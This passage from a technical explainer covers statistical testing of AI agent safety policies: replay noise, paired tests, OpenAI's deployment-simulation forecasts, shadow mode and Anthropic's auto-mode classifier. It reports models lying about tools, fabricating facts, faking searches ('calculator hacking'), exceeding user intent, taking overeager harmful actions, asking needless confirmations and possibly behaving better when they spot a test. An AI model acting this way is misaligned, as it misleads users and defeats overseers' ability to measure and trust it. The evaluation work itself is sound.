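For p = 2%, this is about 0.12%. The table shows how many changed decisions the shop should expect when it compares an unchanged policy with itself on 500 cases that all have the same p.

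| Chance that a run departs | Changed decisions, one run each | Changed decisions, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 1 |
| 10% | 90 | 27 |
| 40% | 240 | 228 |
| 50% | 250 | 250 |

Voting works very well in the first row and hardly at all in the last two. A case near the decision boundary has no usual answer to recover, so the result of a vote is about as random as the result of a single replay.

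Real test sets mix stable and unstable cases. Suppose 480 of the 500 cases never vary and the policy's decision on each of the other 20 is a coin toss. The average departure rate is still 2%, but a self-comparison gives about 10 changed decisions, even with three votes per case. If voting barely reduces the noise, the shop probably has a few borderline cases rather than a little randomness in every case. The remedy is to read those borderline cases and clarify the policy's instructions.

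Larsen's results for Llama are consistent with this. He compared the verdicts from small numbers of runs with the verdict from a larger sample. A single run agreed with the larger sample 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Three runs raised agreement only to about 95% at the higher temperatures. He recommends one run at temperature 0, three at a low temperature and more at higher ones.

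A majority vote can also hide a danger, because the live policy normally decides each call only once. A policy that allows a leak in 40% of runs will allow it in 40% of live attempts, even if most tests end with a majority for "block". The shop should record the share of runs in which the policy blocked each case, and use the majority only to find decisions that have clearly changed.

If the policy outputs a single word and the model reports its probabilities, the shop may not need repeated runs to find the unstable cases. It can check the probability the model assigned to "block" and flag every case near 50%. Kübler and colleagues discuss a similar measure for predicting which benchmark answers will change.

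### Testing the disagreements

Suppose the shop runs both policies on its benign cases. The proposed policy blocks 14 that the current one allows, and allows 5 that the current one blocks. The proposed policy looks worse, but this difference could be due to chance.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 19 cases on which the policies disagree. If neither policy were better, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance that 19 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 5:

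p = 2 × P(at most 5 heads in 19 tosses) = 2 × 16,664 ÷ 524,288 ≈ 0.06

This is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The factor of two covers a split in either direction. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon leave it out because they test only whether a model has got worse after being made cheaper to run. Without it, the shop's p-value would be 0.03, which is below the threshold. Both versions are legitimate, but the shop has to choose one before it sees the result.

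Comparing the two false block rates as if they came from separate samples can hide a real decline, because both policies faced the same cases. In an example from Kübler and colleagues, two models each get about half the answers right and disagree on about 10% of them. Treating their scores as independent overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. With the paired test, Kübler and colleagues could confirm drops in accuracy as small as 0.3%.

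Cases on which the policies agree add runs but no evidence to this test, so Kübler and colleagues suggest removing cases whose results are unlikely to change. Their method cut one large benchmark almost in half. The shop could do the same and run the remaining cases more times, but it could no longer calculate a false block rate from them. It should also keep every case that must never fail, however stable its results look.

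*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out that McNemar's test treats each outcome as fixed, so it doesn't measure how much a second run would differ. Noise shouldn't favor either direction on average, because an unchanged policy compared with itself should produce about as many new blocks as new allows. But noise can still hide a real change. If the 14 and 5 are genuine and noise adds 10 to each, the split becomes 24 to 15 and p rises to 0.20. Repeated runs remove some of these random disagreements.

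Testing many groups of cases creates the opposite problem. If the shop tests ten independent kinds of benign case at the 0.05 threshold, it has up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The usual fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each kind would need a p-value below 0.005.

A high p-value doesn't mean a policy is safe to release. If the policies disagree on five cases and all five are new false blocks, the two-sided p-value is 0.0625, which is the lowest that five disagreements can produce and still above 0.05.

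### How little a small set can show

If a policy misses nothing in 300 independent risky cases, its actual rate of false allows could still be close to 1%. If the rate is r, the probability of no misses in 300 cases is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 1%. When a test finds no misses, the 95% upper bound on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. Supporting a claim of less than one miss in 1,000 would therefore require about 3,000 cases with no misses.

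Results with misses are also less precise than they look. Anthropic's false allow rate of 17% on 52 overeager actions is 9 misses, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. A new version with 5 misses might be no better, even though it would look like a large improvement.

These calculations count independent cases. Suppose the 300 cases come from 60 sessions with five calls each. Calls in one session share a customer, a conversation and often the same wording, so a policy that handles one correctly will probably handle the others correctly too. Statisticians estimate the effective number of cases as:

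effective cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of cases, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation within a group, from 0 for unrelated cases to 1 for copies. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 cases count as only 100 independent cases, and the upper limit after a clean result rises from 1% to 3%. If the five calls in each session are exact copies, the shop has only 60 independent cases and a limit of about 5%. Running 30 cases ten times each gives a good estimate of how the policy handles those 30, but it doesn't produce 300 independent cases.

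The same problem affects McNemar's test. If 8 of the shop's 14 newly blocked calls come from one long session and the other 6 come from separate sessions, the fair comparison is 7 sessions against 5, and p rises from 0.06 to 0.77. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* has a similar problem because several agents attempt the same programming tasks, so it adds up the agents' results for each task and counts the tasks on which one method did better overall.

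### Calls that a replay cannot reproduce

Hong, She and colleagues (2026) had to decide what to do when a replayed agent doesn't repeat its original call. Their paper, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studies symbolic guardrails, which are fixed checks in ordinary program code. One check ensures that an airline agent cancels a ticket only for the customer who owns it. The researchers ran the checks without enforcing them to find out how often agents would break such rules without the guardrails.

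Some checks need information that the agent's original call doesn't contain. The agent cancels a ticket by giving only the ticket number, for instance, but the check also needs the customer's identity. The researchers handled this as follows:

1. They paused the run and went back to the moment before the agent chose its call.
2. They asked the model again, this time with a version of the tool that also required the customer's identity.
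3. If the model made the same call with the same original arguments and added the identity, they ran the check on it.
4. If the model couldn't supply the identity, they counted the run as unsafe.
5. If the model chose another tool or changed the original arguments, they tried again up to five times, and then recorded the outcome as unknown.
6. They returned to the original call and let the run continue, so that the check didn't influence the agent.

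| Test without guardrails | Unsafe | Unknown | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks, GPT-4o | 52.0% | 0.0% | 48.0% |
| Airline tasks, GPT-5 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| Medical records, general-purpose tools, GPT-5 | 39.0% | 9.7% | 51.3% |
| Medical records, specific tools, GPT-5 | 23.0% | 0.3% | 76.7% |

The unknown runs have their own column, so readers can see that GPT-5's violation rate on the airline tasks is between 20% and 30%. Dropping those runs would have given 22%, but only by assuming that they resemble the others. That is doubtful, because a call that the agent doesn't repeat may have been uncertain in the first place. Step 4 is cautious, but it puts missing information in the same column as proven violations. The shop would do better to count the two separately.

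Retrying is reasonable here because the researchers only wanted missing information about a call the agent had already made. Replaying a policy until it produced the expected decision would be wrong, because each discarded run would be a real example of the policy producing a different decision.

The study also shows how much statistical significance depends on the number of tasks. GPT-4o completed 36% of the 50 airline tasks without guardrails and 48% with them, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.18. On 100 tasks for an in-car assistant, GPT-5 improved by a similar amount, from 59% to 72%, with a p-value below 0.01.

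### Pass, fail and undecided

A test that can only pass or fail forces the shop to make a decision even when it has too little evidence. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests of agents whose behaviour varies. The shop could call it undecided and apply it to each of its limits:

- The policy passes if the whole interval for its error rate is within the limit.
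- It fails if the whole interval is beyond the limit.
- It is undecided if the limit falls inside the interval.

A policy that misses 9 of 52 cases has a miss rate of 17%, with an interval of 9% to 30%. It would fail a limit of 5%, pass a limit of 35% and be undecided at 20%, which lies inside the interval. If the shop could only pass or fail a policy, it would compare 17% with 20% and release this one.

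A policy with inconclusive test results shouldn't go live by default, or the easiest way to get a change released would be to test it on very few cases. More runs will help if the policy gives different answers on the same case, but if its answers are steady and the test set is small, only new cases will help.

More runs can be expensive when they involve the whole agent rather than only the policy, which costs far less to replay. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario. At his prices of $5 to $15 for a complex agent run, a suite of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 each time.

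A sequential test can reduce the number of runs. Suppose the shop would accept a policy that blocks a certain case 99% of the time but not one that blocks it 90% of the time. It starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each run:

- After a miss, it multiplies the score by 10, because a miss is ten times as likely under the bad policy (10% against 1%).
- After a block, it multiplies the score by 0.91, because a block is slightly less likely under the bad policy (90% against 99%).

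If the shop accepts a 5% chance of rejecting the good policy and a 10% chance of accepting the bad one, it stops the test and fails the policy when the score reaches 18, or stops and passes it when the score drops to about 0.1. Two misses in a row end the test at once, while a policy that never misses passes after 24 runs. The shop must set these thresholds in advance. If it calculated an ordinary p-value after every run and stopped as soon as it liked the answer, its error rates would be much higher than it thought.

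Bhardwaj reports that sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78% in his experiments, which covered three scenarios and five models. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that no method yet handles variation from prompts, models, tools, memory and outside systems together.

### When one false allow is enough

Statistical tests are for questions about rates. If the policy lets the agent email the customer list to a stranger even once, the shop doesn't need a statistical test to know that the policy can do this. One false allow should stop the release if the case is on the shop's list of cases that must never fail and the saved record confirms that the policy allowed the action. Without that record, the result could be due to a grader error or a broken replay.

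A majority vote is the wrong rule for such cases. Suppose the policy blocks the leak in nine runs out of ten. It would win almost every vote, but an attacker who could try ten times would get through with a probability of 65% if the attempts were independent:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The shop should therefore run these cases many times and count any allow as a failure. It should also run the current policy the same number of times to see whether the fault is new. Ten clean runs are still compatible with a policy that allows the leak up to 26% of the time.

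For less serious cases, a single new false allow is weak evidence that the new policy is worse. If the new policy lets the agent send a customer a slightly out-of-date price list in one run, the current policy may well allow the same thing in its next run. The limits on overall rates are enough for these cases.

When a decision must never vary, it is often best to use a fixed check instead of a language model. Hong and colleagues looked at 126 safety and security requirements for three kinds of agent and judged that fixed checks could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. Nearly all of those needed only simple checks, such as comparing a customer's identity with the name on a ticket. The shop can also use a fixed check to count the customer records in an email, and it will give the same answer on every replay.

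## How well does replay predict what happens live?

A replay that gives the same answer every time can still be a bad forecast. To measure its accuracy, a team has to record the replay's predictions, release the change and compare those predictions with live results. OpenAI published a large comparison of this kind in June 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series releases.

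OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, tests a new model rather than a new safety policy. It has the new model write the next reply in an old conversation, while a policy replay keeps the agent's recorded action and applies the new policy to it. The accuracy figures below therefore don't apply to the shop's refund rule. But the shop can copy how OpenAI checked its forecasts and traced their errors, and it faces the same problems with old traffic.

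### Making the forecasts

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a grader model check every reply for each known kind. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same grader on the new model's real replies.

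The simulation covers one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are forbidden content, such as harassment, and the other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as claiming to be working in the background. They registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. These revised forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

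After seeing the results, the researchers corrected two mistakes in the figures they compared their method with. Both corrections made the method look worse.

### What the forecasts got right

When the change was large, the simulation usually predicted correctly whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the live rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got the direction right in 7 (54%).

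Three of the usual test's six wrong predictions were about extremism. No model failed any of the test's extremism prompts, so it predicted no change there. Without extremism, the two methods are much closer, with the simulation right in 9 of 10 cases and the usual test in 7. On smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the usual test in 9, so neither did much better than chance.

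The forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the live rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs (20 kinds of misbehaviour in three releases). A logarithmic scale treats a rise from 1 to 10 cases per 100,000 replies like a rise from 10 to 100, so rare kinds count as much as common ones. This means the simulation could tell common misbehaviour from rare, but the predicted rates could still be wrong. Forecasts that were all exactly five times too low would have a correlation of 1. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the live rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7.

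The model is also less likely to detect the test. When asked whether a conversation came from a test or from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of conventional tests as tests. This matters when the shop reruns its agent, because the agent could behave better if it recognised that a customer was invented.

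### What the forecasts got wrong

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the simplest one, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The table shows some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
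| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, where the live rate was 21 times the forecast. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

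To score the forecasts, the researchers measured how improbable each one made the live results. If p is the forecast rate and the behaviour appears in K of N live replies, the penalty is:

−(K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)) ÷ N

The simulation had a lower (better) penalty than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average penalty was slightly higher (one-sided p = 0.66). The result therefore doesn't support the claim that simulation is better overall. Common kinds of misbehaviour affect this average most. The simulation did better than the no-change forecast on lying about tools, but worse by almost the same amount on fabricated facts.

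The simulation came closer to the live rate than a no-change forecast did for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. This pattern is of limited use because nobody knows before a release which rates will change. A no-change forecast is also bound to do badly on a group chosen for its large changes.

The shop should make the same comparison. If its false block rate has been about 1% for months, it learns little from a replay that forecasts 1%, but a replay that correctly forecasts a jump to 3% is useful.

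Calculator hacking also shows that finding a problem is easier than measuring it. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automatic search would have found it in simulated replies before that model's release. But the same method badly underestimated the behaviour in GPT-5.4. Calculator hacking was also the only new kind of misbehaviour they know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so this case is weak evidence about what else the search might miss.

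### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the test environment differs from the live service. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to its own users' conversations. The total error is then a product:

forecast ÷ live rate = (forecast ÷ second simulation) × (second simulation ÷ live rate)

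The forecast and the second simulation use the same model and test environment, so any difference between them comes from the forecast's use of older conversations. Any difference between the second simulation and the live rate comes from the test environment, because both involve the same model and traffic from the same period.

The two errors can partly cancel. If older conversations double the forecast and the environment cuts it to a third, the forecast is two thirds of the live rate and looks fairly accurate.

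The largest errors came mostly from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software than the live service uses. They say they have since fixed this.

Redaction may also have distorted some results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that removing personal details from conversations may have led to false reports of fabricated facts. For example, if redaction removed a name from a conversation, the model's correct use of that name could look invented.

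The shop already checks its replay environment by rerunning the current policy and comparing its decisions with the recorded ones. Once the new policy is live, the shop can rerun it on October's log and compare the result with the forecast from September's log to see how much the change in traffic affects the result.

Replayed prompts should also go through the same software as live traffic. Uber's system rejects prompts above a length limit without running the classifier, and Pal and colleagues report that these make up 2.1% of production traffic. A replay that sent those prompts straight to the classifier would record decisions that the live system never makes.

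### Changes in traffic over time

OpenAI based its GPT-5.4 forecast on conversations from December 11 to January 31 and measured the live results from March 12 to 26. By then some students had new assignments and some companies had new products, and people may have learned to use ChatGPT differently.

Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in misbehaviour rates while a single model was in service was larger than the median change from one model to the next. The reverse was true for the categories that varied most. Updates to the models' instructions explain some of the variation, so not all of it can be attributed to users. The researchers conclude that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations.

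Recent traffic isn't always the best guide to live traffic, though. If the shop tests its $500 refund limit on November's log, it will see few large refunds, because people are still buying the presents they will return in January. The shop should add last January's log if it still has it, and report the block rate week by week. If the weekly rate ranges from 0.8% to 2%, a forecast of 1.2% is too precise.

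Forecasts can be much more accurate when traffic stays the same. Zhao and colleagues' reruns predicted the live harm rate to within a percentage point, but in a sandbox with no real users.

### Simulated tools

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chats, since one session can involve hundreds of tool calls. OpenAI couldn't run an unreleased model on its own systems to test whether it would damage them, so Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' responses, using a sample of about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

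They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that a repeated call gets its original result, including any failures
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a database of real calls and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

To test realism, another GPT-5.4 judged which of two endings to the same session was real and which was simulated. When the simulation had no extra help, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 was also the agent in the simulation, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real sessions.

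A realistic response can still be wrong. If the shop's simulator gives a sofa's price as $1,480 when it was $1,840, no judge would notice, but a policy that compares refunds with prices would make the wrong decision. For a policy replay, the shop should therefore check the fields its rules use against its own records. Similar overall rates are the more useful evidence here, because they measure the result the simulation is supposed to predict.

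OpenAI has continued to use the method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that many of the company's observations about GPT-5.6 Sol came from simulated deployments, including the finding that the model goes beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious warnings for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are also forecasts, and their accuracy can only be checked against live results.

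### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. They had three newer models each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

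*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with live rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. Replaying WildChat conversations revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the live one, although the conversations took place long before that model existed.

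Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for the other kinds. This isn't surprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

A new shop with no log could use public conversations in the same way to get a rough idea of which kinds of false blocks are common, but not to choose a refund limit, because those conversations contain no refunds.

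### What recorded traffic cannot contain

If the shop gives its agent a new tool for cancelling subscriptions, the old log has no calls to that tool. The log may include customers asking to cancel, but not what the agent does when it can cancel for them, so the shop has to write the first test cases by hand.

**New users.** OpenAI's sample left out business accounts, users who don't share their data and every conversation with an attached file, so its results describe the remaining traffic best. The shop's recorded traffic would have a similar gap if the shop started selling to hotels, since a hotel that orders 40 beds may well ask for a $6,000 refund.

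Replay can miss rare harms. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a random sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000.

A team can look harder where it expects trouble and then correct for having done so. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions. Suppose the shop's log for the year holds 600,000 calls, including 6,000 emails with attachments to outside addresses. Reviewers check 3,000 of those emails and 3,000 of the other calls. They find six leaks among the emails and none among the rest. Since they checked half of the emails, the estimate is:

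6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 leaks

A random sample of 6,000 calls would have contained, on average, 0.12 of those 12 leaks. But if no leaks turn up in 3,000 of the other group's 594,000 calls, the leak rate there could still be as high as 0.1%, or nearly 600 leaks. The method works well only if the shop already knows where most leaks happen.

The attacks in a log are the ones people tried against the old policy. Once a new policy blocks them, some attackers will give up and others will try something else. A replay holds their messages fixed, so it tends to overestimate how much harm a stricter policy will prevent. Honest customers also adapt, by rewording requests that the policy refused. New attacks from a red team can reveal weaknesses that the logged attacks miss, but they can't show how often real attackers will find them.

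### Shadow mode

Shadow mode addresses some of these gaps because it runs the proposed policy on traffic from current customers and features. Uber compares each new policy's shadow decisions on a sample of live traffic with the active policy's decisions.

Pal and colleagues warn that the disagreements are examples to investigate, not an error rate. Suppose the shop's two policies disagree on 300 of 100,000 legitimate calls, or 0.3%. Reviewers find that the proposed policy wrongly blocks 80 of them and the current one blocks the other 220. Both policies also block another 500 legitimate calls, so those don't appear among the disagreements.

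| Measure | Calls | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 300 | 0.30% |
| False blocks, current policy | 720 | 0.72% |
| False blocks, proposed policy | 580 | 0.58% |

The shop can't work out either error rate from the 0.3%. It needs labels for the disagreements and for a sample of the calls where the policies agree.

A block rate has the same weakness. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto. It calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure can't support either claim unless someone has checked how many of the blocked actions were harmful.

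Shadow mode can also reveal practical problems that a replay on a quiet machine would miss. In Uber's load test, the slowest 1% of policy checks took at least 77 milliseconds at five requests per second and at least 104 at fifty. If the shop's agent goes ahead whenever a check times out, a slow policy can let through actions on busy days that it would otherwise have blocked.

Shadow mode is no better than a recorded trace at showing what would happen after the new policy first deviates from the current one, because only the current policy's decisions take effect.

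### Limited enforcement and rollback

The next step is to enforce the policy on a small part of the traffic, as Uber does after shadow mode. This is the first step that shows how customers and the live agent react to the new decisions.

The shop could start with a random 5% of its customers. It should assign policies by customer rather than by call, so that someone who tries again gets the same policy. The trial should run long enough to collect about 7,700 labelled legitimate calls under each policy, which would give it an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false block rate from 1% to 1.5%. It will need more calls if many come from the same customers. A trial with 500 calls could detect a severe problem, but it would probably miss that rise.

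A small trial is the wrong choice for an urgent repair. If the current policy is leaking customer lists, 95% of customers would stay exposed while the shop collected trial data.

Companies also differ on whether to risk blocking too much or too little at first. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI began with strict cybersecurity safeguards that block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It accepts that they disrupt some legitimate users, lets those users retry on a less capable model, and plans to reduce the disruption over time. This approach makes sense where wrongly allowing a request could do lasting damage.

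Anthropic staged the release of auto mode, making it the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from August 14, 2026, while large companies still had to switch it on. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This fallback limits the damage from false blocks, but false allows don't trigger it.

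If a trial goes badly, the team needs to be able to restore the previous policy quickly. Uber can do this without changing its software because it stores each policy as a fixed configuration, separate from the software that runs it. The shop should decide beforehand what will trigger a rollback, such as one confirmed leak or a false block rate above 2%.

A rollback restores the old rules but doesn't undo what happened under the new ones. The shop can resend a delivery notice that the new policy blocked, but it can't take back a customer list that the policy let through. It should therefore loosen rules in small steps, for example by raising the refund limit from $500 to $600 before trying $2,000.

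### Live sessions with and without auto mode

Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real use, based on the flagged sessions that it graded for severity in May and June 2026. These sessions came from accounts that allow such analysis. At a severity of 7 or more out of 10, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

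Those are shares of flagged sessions, and the post doesn't say how often each kind of session gets flagged. Suppose the safety systems flag 1 in 1,000 manually approved sessions and 1 in 400 auto mode sessions:

| Approval | Flagged sessions per 100,000 | Share with serious harm | Serious harm per 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 100 | 6.3% | 6.3 |
| Auto mode | 250 | 2.4% | 6.0 |

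With those invented rates, the two would be about equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, so the people who approve actions by hand may do riskier work. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions, so readers can't tell how precise the percentages are.

A controlled experiment by Anthropic avoids most of these problems, because people and auto mode judged the same commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, though, so they may have been less careful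 than people with something to lose.

Both results suggest that auto mode is safer than a tired user, which Anthropic needed to know before it changed the default. They don't show how well Anthropic's offline tests predict live errors. Its March tests gave a false allow rate of 17% on real overeager actions, but the August post gives no live rate to compare it with.
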